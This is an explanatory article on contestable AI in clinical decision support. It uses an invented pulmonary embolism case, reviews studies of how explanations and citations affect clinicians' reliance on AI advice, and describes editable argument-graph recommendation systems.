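# Contestable AI in clinical decision support

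## What it means for a doctor to contest an AI recommendation

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient. Simple versions warn when two prescriptions clash. Newer ones use machine learning, which derives its rules from past cases rather than from a programmer, to estimate risks, read scans or rank possible diagnoses. Such a system is contestable when someone can dispute an output on stated grounds and the dispute affects the decision or the system. Patients, regulators and hospital managers may want that power too. For the clinician, contestability means being able to inspect the basis for a recommendation, dispute it and still make the final decision.

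Doctors need to be able to contest an AI recommendation because a system that performs well on average can still be wrong about a particular patient. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, cite a review of medical imaging that found 20,530 papers, of which only 25 compared AI directly with health professionals and had enough data to pool. The reviewers judged AI and health professionals to be about equal. Ploug and Holm add that even models that outperform doctors will misdiagnose some people.

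### An invented case

A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness. The hospital's system analyzes her electronic record and ranks pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung, first among the possible causes. It estimates the probability at 30% and recommends a CT scan with contrast dye, as it does whenever the probability exceeds 15%. At lower probabilities, it recommends a blood test first. The estimate depends most on three entries: low blood oxygen, a heart rate of 112, and knee replacement surgery three weeks ago, which raises the risk of clots.

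The doctor doubts the recommendation because he hears wheezing in the patient's chest, she has had asthma since childhood, and her kidneys work poorly, which is a reason to avoid the dye. But an embolism can kill within hours and wheezing does not rule one out, so he may be wrong to doubt the recommendation.

The doctor can do four things about the recommendation, all of which people tend to call contesting. He can ask for its grounds and learn that the knee operation contributed heavily to it. He can dispute a fact or an inference. The patient tells him that the surgeon postponed the operation, so the record is wrong. The heart rate is correct, but the ambulance crew measured it after giving her salbutamol, an inhaled asthma drug that speeds up the heart, so it is weak evidence of a clot. He can override the advice by ordering the blood test and treating the asthma. And he can try to get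 the system changed by reporting that the surgical booking software passes on planned operations as completed ones.

Hospitals can provide any of these without the others. A doctor may be free to dismiss the advice with one click but have nowhere to record that the operation never happened, so the next patient with a postponed operation gets the same inflated risk estimate. Or the system may accept the correction and recalculate, while the hospital's rules make departing from its advice so laborious that few doctors try. On the definition above, asking for the grounds of a recommendation only prepares for a challenge. An override without a reason changes the decision, but nobody can learn from it or respond to it.

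### Where the idea comes from

*Designing Contestability*, a 2017 paper by Hirsch and colleagues on machine learning in mental health, introduced contestability to the field as a design aim for expert users. As Ploug and Holm summarise it, the paper recommends releasing a system in phases and rewarding expert users for feedback that improves its accuracy. It also recommends letting users trace an aggregate score back to what produced it, and keeping a record of their disagreements with the system's behaviour as a check on bias and misuse. In the case of the breathless patient, the doctor could then see that the knee operation contributed to the 30% and leave a note that someone would read.

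Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, extended the idea of contestability to the professions, and to clinical decision support in particular. They argued that it has advantages over transparency and explainability, the usual remedies for opaque systems, because it keeps professionals actively engaged with a system's processes and outputs. They thought the laws and professional standards then in force did this less well. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), the book chapter version, argues that laws and norms can encourage challenges, but designers still have to build the means of making them.

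Ploug and Holm shifted the focus of contestability from the expert to the patient. They started from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to contest them. They argued that a right merely to say "I disagree" is empty, so they identified thirteen pieces of information, covering four aspects of an AI diagnosis, that a patient would need in order to contest it.

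| What the patient may contest | What she must be able to find out |
|---|---|
| Use of her data | Which types of data the system used; where they came from |
| Bias | What data the developers trained it on; who labelled those data; what tests for bias it went through |
| Diagnostic performance | How well it performs; how anyone established that; which inputs mattered most; what the alternatives are and how probable; what would reopen the diagnosis |
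| Division of labour | What the AI contributed; what the professionals contributed; who is responsible |

Ploug and Holm require less than some definitions of explainability do. Simulatability, for example, requires that a person could work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time, which rules out all deep learning. Ploug and Holm ask only for the key inputs and for facts about how the system was developed, so their requirements don't rule out any type of model or reduce accuracy. Developers and hospitals must do the extra work of collecting this information and training staff to pass it on. Patients should always be told that a doctor used AI advice, but they need not be given all thirteen items unless they ask.

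By then the vocabulary had split. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) uses "designing for contestability" for tools that serve expert users and "designing for contestation" for procedures that let people challenge decisions about themselves. Later design research combined the two under the name "contestable AI by design". Under this approach, people should be able to intervene at every stage of a system's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. The approach includes controls for the person operating the system as well as appeals and outside scrutiny. Much of that literature is conceptual, and few of its proposals are based on tests in a working setting.

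### When the person who contests also decides

Most recent writing on contestability concerns the person affected by a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving that person information that provides sufficient grounds to demand that the decision be revoked. The paper distinguishes this from recourse, which helps someone get a better decision next time (for example, by doing an extra internship before the next job application), and from justification, which concerns whether the model should be used at all. Experts assess justification by looking at the model's whole track record, whereas in a contest the individual has to find the error.

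Very little of this applies to a doctor. When he reads the recommendation, no decision has been made yet, so he has nothing to revoke and nobody to petition. He needs enough information to make up his own mind, usually within minutes. He has evidence the system lacks, from the stethoscope and from the patient's account, and he is trained to interpret it. He also sees hundreds of recommendations from the same system, so its track record, which Huang and Grote leave to experts, should affect how seriously he takes the next one.

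Doctors and loan applicants also have different incentives to contest. A rejected loan applicant contests because the decision hurts her, and she has no reason to question an approval. A doctor has to be ready to question even advice that looks reasonable, and if he contests it wrongly, the patient may go home with a clot. The number of successful challenges can therefore measure how well a procedure for loan applicants works, but counting doctors' challenges is uninformative until someone has determined which ones were justified.

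Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma find three competing proposals in the ethical literature for what should happen when a clinician and an AI system disagree: the clinician defers to the AI when that is justified, the clinician overrules it, or a second human gives an opinion. Any of these can settle a disagreement without anyone learning what it was about. In the running case, the cause is a booking error, and a colleague asked for a second opinion might read the same faulty record.

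*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement as a diagnostic signal. It recommends that the clinician recheck the inputs, the evidence, any missing features and the system's intended use, and try another method or seek a second opinion when the stakes justify it. The clinician can also challenge the objective behind an output. In the invented case, the 15% threshold might reflect a fear of missed clots or a shortage of scanner time, and a doctor who accepts the 30% figure may still reject the threshold. The framework is a reasoned proposal synthesized from 21 sources that one author coded, and nobody has yet validated it in clinical use.

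### Why an explanation is not enough

Researchers have questioned the obvious way to make a recommendation contestable, which is to attach an explanation. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make a more general argument, with proofs, in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Their examples are loans and accusations of cheating in exams, but the reasoning applies to any system that compares a probability with a threshold.

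Let x be the true facts about the patient that the system takes into account, p(x) the real probability of an embolism given those facts, and τ the threshold for scanning, here 15%. Advice to scan is correct, in the sense that Freiesleben and colleagues call epistemic, if p(x) is greater than τ. The system has no direct access to x or p, so it applies an estimate of p, learned from data, to the recorded facts, which may differ from the true ones. Contesting the advice on epistemic grounds means showing that the system's estimated probability and p(x) fall on opposite sides of τ.

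Common explanation methods describe how the model's output behaves around the patient's data. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have altered the output, for example that the system would not have recommended a scan if the patient's heart rate had been below 95. LIME fits a simple linear model to the system's behaviour near this patient and reports whether each feature raises or lowers the output. Anchors finds a set of conditions under which the output almost always stays the same. Suppose LIME reports that higher blood oxygen makes an embolism more likely. The doctor knows this is backwards and thinks he has found an error. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if his medical intuition is right and the linear model fits closely enough, the conflict shows only that the probability estimate is off somewhere near this patient's data. Conflicts with counterfactuals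 or Anchors can show slightly more, namely that the system gives a wrong decision somewhere nearby. Neither result establishes that the advice about this patient is wrong, and both tell the doctor little, since most models err somewhere.

Huang and Grote look at how decisions go wrong and reach a similar conclusion about counterfactuals. They find that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in the data. In the running case, for example, an explanation that mentions only the heart rate gives the doctor no reason to look at the knee operation, which is where the error is.

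Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision, one of which is an incorrect feature value. When the doctor removes the wrongly recorded operation, the recalculated probability drops from 30% to 12%, below the threshold. This is a strong ground because whoever relies on the model has to accept its output for the corrected input. Contesting a decision this way requires what the paper calls what-if access, the ability to run the model on other inputs. Huang and Grote propose much the same remedy, letting the person run a limited number of queries with counterfactuals they choose.

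Another ground for contesting a recommendation is overruling evidence, which means facts that the model never considers. A student accused of cheating can produce her drafts, and in the same way a doctor can point to the patient's wheeze, and perhaps to how her breathing eases after the inhaler. This is probably the most common ground for disagreement at a bedside, and recalculating can't help because the system has no field for entering these facts.

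The remaining kind is predictive multiplicity. Developers could have trained many equally successful models on the same data, varying only details such as the random starting point. Suppose 70 of 100 such models put this patient above 15% and 30 put her below. Either the 30 or the 70 are wrong about her, depending on whether the scan is warranted. Provided the record is accurate, a model picked at random from the set therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a decision with this defect indefensible. That is persuasive when a bank is deciding on a loan, because the bank could approve it. A doctor who learns of the split still has to choose and can't tell from it which group of models is wrong, so for him it is more a sign of uncertainty than an objection.

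The scheme's highest standard of correctness also fits medical tests poorly. It counts a decision as correct if it matches the true state of affairs, as when a loan applicant would in fact have repaid. That suits a diagnosis, but ordering a scan at a 30% probability of a clot may be right even if the scan finds none. A hospital that scored every clear scan as a system error would teach its doctors to scan too little.

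### Five design requirements

The four acts and the limits of explanation lead to five requirements for a contestable system.

- Inspectable grounds. The doctor can see which facts about this patient the recommendation rests on, where they came from and what evidence connects them to the conclusion.
- A way to dispute them. He can correct a fact, reject an inference or add something the system lacks. Argument graphs, which lay out a recommendation as statements that support or attack one another, are one design for this.
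- A response that depends on the merits. The output changes when the objection is sound and stays put when it is not. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test of ten language models in which the bare question "Are you sure?", with no new clinical information, lowered diagnostic accuracy.
- Calibrated uncertainty, with its source. Of patients given a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 should have an embolism, and the doctor should learn whether the doubt comes from a poor record, an unfamiliar kind of patient or evidence that conflicts.
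- A usable override. The doctor can act against the advice quickly and without penalty, whatever the law says about who answers for the result, and the reason he gives reaches someone who can change the system.

A system can meet all five requirements and leave patients no better off, because doctors may ignore the controls or use them to defend a mistake. Whether the requirements help has to be tested empirically, with a suitable measure.

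### Automation bias and the two measures of reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. If the doctor has heard the wheeze and knows that the operation never took place, but still orders the scan because the AI recommends it, he may be showing automation bias. If he had no evidence against the advice, following it would be an ordinary error. Ploug and Holm note evidence that decision support may improve practitioners' performance, but may also lead to over-reliance and a loss of skill.

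Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, blame the form of the advice. They argue that most tools give doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own judgement, and offer mainly algorithmic explanations to justify it. They connect this with two known causes of diagnostic error, anchoring (holding on to a first impression) and premature closure (settling on an answer before considering the evidence). An embolism at the top of a ranked list could easily become that first impression. The paper is a perspective article about sepsis in children, and it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't measure it.

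To measure how a doctor relies on an AI, researchers record his answer before he sees its advice, then look at what he does when he and the AI disagree and one of them is right. Suppose that in 50 cases the doctor is wrong at first and the AI is right, and he switches to its answer in 30. His relative AI reliance is 30 out of 50, or 60%. In another 20 cases he is right at first and the AI is wrong. He keeps his answer in 12 and gives it up in 8, so his relative self-reliance is 12 out of 20, also 60%. Automation bias lowers relative self-reliance, but a low figure does not prove automation bias, because a doctor can also abandon a right answer when the evidence is weak.

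To see how these numbers affect average accuracy, we can add 110 cases in which the doctor and the AI are both right at first and 20 in which both are wrong, assuming that the advice doesn't change the doctor's answer in any of them. Doctor A is the doctor just described, Doctor B switches to the AI's answer more readily, and Doctor C always takes it.

| | Cases | Doctor A right | Doctor B right | Doctor C right |
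|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 50 | 30 | 38 | 50 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 20 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Both wrong at first | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 200 | 76% | 76% | 80% |
| Relative AI reliance | | 60% | 76% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Without AI, each doctor would be right in 130 cases, or 65%, so all three improve with it. Doctors A and B are equally accurate, although B gives up a right answer in 16 cases and A in only 8. Doctor C, who contests nothing, has the highest average accuracy. A study that reported only accuracy would show no difference between A and B and would suggest that both should adopt C's habits.

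On these figures, C's patients are better off on average than A's, and anyone defending contestability has to accept that. But C cannot reach the 90% that a doctor would score by switching to the AI's answer in all 50 cases where it was right and keeping their own in all 20 where it was wrong. Contestability is worth having if it moves doctors towards that figure, which means gaining more correct decisions through higher relative self-reliance than it loses through lower relative AI reliance. A tool that only made doctors more stubborn would raise relative self-reliance to 100% but cut relative AI reliance to zero, returning their score to 65%.

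Relative self-reliance is easy to overlook because it is calculated from few cases. Here, raising it by ten percentage points adds only one point to overall accuracy, while the same rise in relative AI reliance adds 2.5. The better the AI, the fewer such cases there are, and the less relative self-reliance affects overall accuracy. It is also harder to measure, because the 95% confidence interval around 12 out of 20 runs from about 39% to 78%. A trial of ordinary size can therefore miss a large change. Both measures also count every error equally, although a missed embolism and an unnecessary scan have very different consequences for the patient.

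## Explanations and citations as grounds for a challenge

A doctor who doubts a recommendation usually starts with what the system displays beside it, such as a heat map over a scan, a weighted list of the patient's features, a rationale written by a language model, or passages retrieved from guidelines and textbooks. An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output. Faithfulness is separate from correctness, since a faithful explanation may describe a bad inference, and a model that reached the right diagnosis for odd reasons may display a textbook justification for it.

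### How a system produces its grounds

GradCAM, a common method for producing heat maps, measures how strongly the score for the predicted disease responds to each region of the image, as represented in a late layer of the network, and colours the regions accordingly. The software calculates the map after the prediction but from the same network, so the map carries information about which regions influenced the prediction, but not about what the model detected in them. A bright patch over the base of a lung could reflect pneumonia, fluid or a mark left by the X-ray machine.

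Some systems show similar past cases instead. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests software that compares the model's internal description of a new photograph with those of the training images, then displays three close matches. All three have the diagnosis the model predicted, so the doctor never sees a similar-looking case of a different disease.

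Feature weights apply to records rather than images. LIME, described above, is one way to calculate them. SHAP, another standard method, averages how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to different combinations of the others. Both approximate the finished model's behaviour by probing it from outside. In the case of the breathless woman, a list of feature weights would put the knee replacement near the top. The list would accurately show what raised her estimated risk, even though she never had the operation.

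A written rationale can be much further from the model's workings. In the dermatology experiment, an image model chose the diagnosis, and Xu and colleagues then asked GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, to explain it. GPT-4V had no access to what led the image model to its diagnosis, and it wrote a justification even when the diagnosis was wrong.

When one language model both diagnoses and explains, only reasoning written before the diagnosis can influence it, because the model generates text in sequence. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to diagnose patients and explain its answer step by step. The sample output they print gives the diagnosis first, then the findings that support it. They acknowledge earlier research showing that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's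 decision, in which case they do little to help anyone verify its reasoning.

CORA, a dermatology assistant built at the German Cancer Research Center, searches a database of guidelines, a textbook and case reports. One language model plans the search, collects 50 candidate passages and judges whether they suffice. If they don't, it rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. A ranking program picks the ten best passages, and a second language model answers from those ten and lists the ones it used. Because CORA retrieves the passages before it answers, they could have influenced the answer, but only the model's own list indicates which ones did. On 2,207 benchmark questions, the model that CORA's developers later tested with doctors scored only 1.4 percentage points lower without any passages, so it could probably have produced most of its answers from its training alone.

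### Biased advice with its bias on display

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the researchers surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes. Two cases came without AI, to establish a baseline, and six came with AI predictions. According to the medical news service MDedge, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

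In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell 11.3 points when the model was systematically biased, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. Some explanations made the fault visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A doctor who noticed that a pneumonia prediction was based on bone density would have had good reason to discard it. Perhaps few noticed, or perhaps a coloured patch on a chest image looks like ordinary evidence unless the reader is already suspicious.

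Even with sound models, heat maps seem to help clinicians little beyond what the prediction already provides. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

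### What citations did to doctors' decisions

A cited passage ought to be more useful to a sceptical doctor than a heat map, because the doctor can read it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians from 21 countries. Nearly all had finished their residency, and 20 had at least ten years' experience since then. Each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported that answer, regardless of whether the answer seemed right, before keeping or changing their original choice.

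The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed level and one got worse. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance were almost equal, at 64.3% and 64.6%, so the physicians seem to have distinguished well between CORA's right and wrong answers. However, the pattern changes when the cases are divided by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

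| | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right | 121 | 50 | 171 |
| Doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 (76.9%) | 17 (34.0%) | 110 (64.3%) |
| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Doctor kept the right answer | 8 (34.8%) | 23 (92.0%) | 31 (64.6%) |

When no citation seemed supportive, doctors almost never gave up a right answer, but they also passed up two thirds of the corrections on offer. When a citation did seem supportive, they took most of the corrections and abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. In other words, they gave way to CORA 77% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. Once a passage had convinced them, they could hardly tell good advice from bad. (The table accounts for 17 of the 23 overturned answers. By subtraction, CORA had agreed with the other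 six.)

Across these 219 disagreements, a cited passage seemed to support 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Apparent support was therefore weak evidence that CORA was right. It raised the chance from 78% to 84%, and its absence lowered the chance to 67%. The doctors treated it as strong evidence, deferring to CORA in 75% of the cases where a passage seemed supportive and 25% of the cases where none did.

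The same counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Here too, a doctor who always copied CORA would have done well on average, and participants scored about five points lower even with the citations. Doctors who followed CORA only when it was right and they were wrong would have reached 94%.

Several features of the study limit what can be concluded from the split. The drop in resistance is based on 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval around 8 out of 23 runs from 17% to 53%. The study did not randomly assign good or bad citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so being inclined to switch may have led them to rate a passage more favorably, rather than the other way around. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations and no group that reconsidered the question without CORA's answer, so some of the overall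 improvement may come from reconsideration.

The questions came from examinations and involved no patients. They were also drawn from the 45% of the benchmark for which CORA classified its retrieved passages as sufficient, which probably makes the citations look better than they would across the whole benchmark. But the researchers withheld source titles so that the ratings would depend on the text alone. A doctor at work could see whether a passage came from a current guideline or an old textbook, and might resist more often.

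Chanda and colleagues blame passages that concern the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer. They argue that when CORA was wrong, no cited source could truly have supported its answer. This is probably true of most of the 23 cases, but it may not hold for all of them, since a textbook can be out of date or an exam's answer key mistaken. They also cite an experiment in which people reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers included citations, even randomly chosen ones.

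### Who checks an explanation, and when

Xu and colleagues compared readers with different amounts of medical knowledge. In their first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. For every participant, the model was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or GPT-4V's written explanation.

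Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They raised lay accuracy by 13.4 points when the model was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 for the bare prediction. Because right predictions outnumbered wrong ones five to one, written explanations still produced the largest average improvement, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the bare prediction. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the format that lowered accuracy most when the model was wrong. If the effects stayed the same size, written explanations would have a higher average than the bare prediction as long as the model was right more than about 58% of the time.

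The misleading texts rarely contained anything invented. In one example, the model mistook an atypical but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half did not match the other. The mole was visibly asymmetric, as atypical moles often are, so a reader who checked the text against the photograph would have found it accurate.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in 12 photographs covering many skin conditions. Without AI, they ranked the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice did almost no measurable harm, whichever explanation came with it. Given the same cases, 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects clinicians, who use an explanation to test a diagnosis they already have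 in mind, whereas lay people use it to form one.

That may be true, but this experiment supports it only weakly, because doctors can abandon a correct diagnosis only if they started with one. The physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions, and if they did as well on those photographs as on the rest, they were initially right in only about 44 cases. That leaves roughly eleven cases for each of the four kinds of display, too few to show resilience. The dermatology specialists in the CORA study, who started at 70.8% accuracy, had more correct diagnoses to lose and did lose some.

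In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the study, Zewe overstates one result by writing that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose more with the prediction alone (25.8 points) than with written explanations (17.7 points), but the difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could help physicians contest advice, because those who know when they are likely to be wrong can better decide which disagreements to pursue.

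Clinicians with a working system also differ in how hard they question it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 16 nephrologists and obstetricians using AICare, which predicts outcomes for patients with end-stage kidney disease and the risk of preterm birth. AICare plots a patient's risk across visits and lists the factors that most influenced the prediction. Clicking a factor opens the patient's measurements over time. A language model adds a written recommendation, and another panel compares the patient with others in the same group.

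Senior clinicians opened and examined the underlying data more than juniors did, and took slightly longer. Zhu and colleagues call this adversarial verification, because the senior clinicians were looking for places where the system's logic would fail. Junior clinicians used the display to organise their own analysis. Clinicians often looked more closely when the output didn't match their expectations, such as when a risk factor was ranked higher than they expected. If the measurements made the ranking plausible, the clinician might reconsider the case without losing trust in the system.

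Participants reported less mental effort and more confidence with AICare than without it, but they were about as accurate, so the added confidence is a doubtful benefit. Because the study had only 16 participants, it is better evidence of how clinicians question an output than of whether their questions catch errors. It also suggests that junior clinicians, who have the least experience to rely on when the advice is wrong, may make little use of a display designed to help them challenge it.

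### From visible reasons to caught errors

A doctor who sees a system's reasons can catch its errors only if the display contains a clue, something more likely to look wrong when the advice is wrong. The doctor must also notice the clue and count it against the conclusion. Developers often assume that seeing the reasons is enough. In Jabbour's trial, the clue was on the screen, but clinicians gained nothing from it. In the melanoma example, there was hardly a clue to notice, because the features were real and only their interpretation was wrong.

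An experiment by Spitzer and colleagues seems at first to support the assumption. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, and gave each radiologist 20 published cases with scans. Radiologists who received a step-by-step rationale scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who received GPT-4's standard output, which had little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to doctors being better able to judge the advice.

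Their figures for wrong advice don't support that. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when a step-by-step rationale accompanied them, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time with the standard output. The rationale looks protective only when compared with the third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the top entry on that list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases. Part of the rationale's advantage over the standard output came from GPT-4's own accuracy, since it diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it explained its steps and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. Errors in the rationale also didn't make radiologists less likely to accept a right diagnosis,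 which they did 94.0% of the time when the rationale contained mistakes and 90.8% when it was sound.

The study also didn't record what each radiologist would have answered alone, so it cannot show how many gave up a correct diagnosis. Other experiments leave out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested explanations only on correct recommendations, so its favourable result doesn't show whether explanations expose errors. Studies of trust have a similar gap. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists had more confidence and trust in a system that explained itself, but this is an improvement only if the system is reliable.

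Grounds are most useful for a challenge when the doctor can compare them with something the model did not produce.

| Ground | What the doctor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Whether the marked region has any bearing on the disease | What the model detected there |
| Feature weight | Whether the recorded value is true, by asking the patient or measuring again | Whether the feature deserves that weight |
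| Written rationale | Whether the findings it mentions are present | Whether they favour this diagnosis over its rivals, and whether they drove the output |
| Retrieved passage | Whether the original source contains it and means what the system claims | Whether it applies to this patient |

The breathless woman's case shows why the choice of check matters. If the system cites a guideline stating that recent knee replacement raises the risk of a clot, the doctor can open the guideline and find that statement. A written rationale would make the same point just as persuasively. Both are medically sound, but neither applies to her because the surgeon postponed the operation. The weighted list looks cruder, but it includes an entry from the patient's record that she can contradict in a few seconds.

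A feature list won't help with every mistake. If the record is accurate but the model has misjudged how the facts combine, the doctor needs outside medical evidence, and a guideline is the natural place to look. It also helps to look for a passage that favours the rival diagnosis, since a system that retrieves support only for its own answer leaves the doctor to find the objections.

Chanda and colleagues propose that systems warn when retrieval was weak, indicate whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject, and require an explicit check before a doctor revises a decision. They also want experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations independently, which would show whether apparent support causes doctors to defer to the system. The proposed check may not be enough, because the physicians in the CORA study already had to rate every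 passage before they could change an answer, and they still abandoned 15 of the 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

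## Recommendations built from arguments a doctor can edit

An argument graph lets a doctor remove a weak reason from the software's advice. The graph is a set of statements, each with a strength, joined by links that record which statements support or attack others. The software calculates its recommendation from these strengths and links, and recalculates it when the doctor changes any of them. A heat map or written rationale can't be edited this way, so a doctor who finds a weak reason in one can only discount it mentally.

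The mathematics dates back to a 1995 framework by Dung that contained only arguments and attacks, according to *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026). Later researchers added support links and degrees of acceptance. *Logic Programming on Knowledge Graph Networks And its Application in Medical Domain* (2026) describes one early medical system, REACT, in which a program and a physician exchanged arguments about the physician's treatment plan. But people had to write the arguments and rules by hand, and Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues say in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) that this limited practical use. Language models can now write them. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), a language model produces arguments for and against a claim, and a fixed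 formula calculates the claim's strength from them.

### From arguments to a recommendation

Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone considers the arguments for and against it. A rule then turns base scores into final strengths. One common rule, DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), starts with the arguments that nothing supports or attacks, which keep their base scores, and works towards the claim at the top.

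Suppose the claim has base score b and its attackers have strengths a₁ to aₙ. DF-QuAD combines the attackers into a single number:

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

It combines the supporters into S in the same way, and a side with no arguments counts as 0. The claim then moves up or down in proportion to the difference between the two sides:

- If S is greater than A, the final strength is b + (1 − b)(S − A).
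- If A is greater than S, the final strength is b − b(A − S).
- If they are equal, the claim keeps its base score.

Suppose the hospital in the running case replaces its risk model with a small argument graph. The claim is "Do the contrast CT now", with a base score of 0.5, and the system recommends the scan if the claim's final strength is above 0.5. The supporting argument is that the patient's knee replacement three weeks ago makes a clot likely (strength 0.6), and the attacking argument is that the dye could harm her kidneys (strength 0.3). The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.65, so the system recommends the scan.

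The doctor adds an attacker, that the patient's wheeze and lifelong asthma explain the breathlessness, and gives it a strength of 0.7. The combined attack is now 1 − (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.79, and the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.79 − 0.6) = 0.405. The system no longer recommends the scan. The risk model had no field for the wheeze, but a doctor can add any statement they can put into words to a graph.

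He can also attack an argument lower down. If he adds "The surgeon postponed the operation" with a strength of 0.9, the strength of the argument about the knee replacement drops from 0.6 to 0.06.

| Doctor's change | Combined support | Combined attack | Final strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Adds the asthma argument | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.405 |
| Adds the postponed operation instead | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
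| Adds both | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.135 |

These strengths are not probabilities. A final strength of 0.135 doesn't mean that 13.5% of such patients have a clot, because it isn't calculated from measured clot rates. Most current systems get their base scores by asking a language model for a number. One example is *ArgLLM-App* (2026), an interactive tool in which users can add supporting and attacking arguments to a graph. The doctor's 0.7 is his own estimate, and the claim's 0.5 is the midpoint, chosen so that the arguments decide the outcome.

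### One patient's graph or everyone's

When the doctor adds the asthma argument, he changes the advice about one woman. If he changes a rule that the system applies to everybody, he also changes the advice his colleagues will get later. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, call these local and global contestability. They count a method as globally contestable if a correction prompted by one case can improve its results on other cases.

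| What the doctor changes | Example | Whose advice changes |
|---|---|---|
| A fact extracted from the record | The knee operation did not take place | This patient's |
| An argument or strength in her graph | Asthma explains the breathlessness | This patient's |
| An argument or strength in the shared graph | A fast heart rate after salbutamol is weak evidence of a clot | Every patient to whom it applies |
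| The definition used to read records | Count an operation only if there is an operation note | Every patient with a planned operation |
| The list of options | Add a lung scan that needs no contrast dye | Every patient with a suspected clot |

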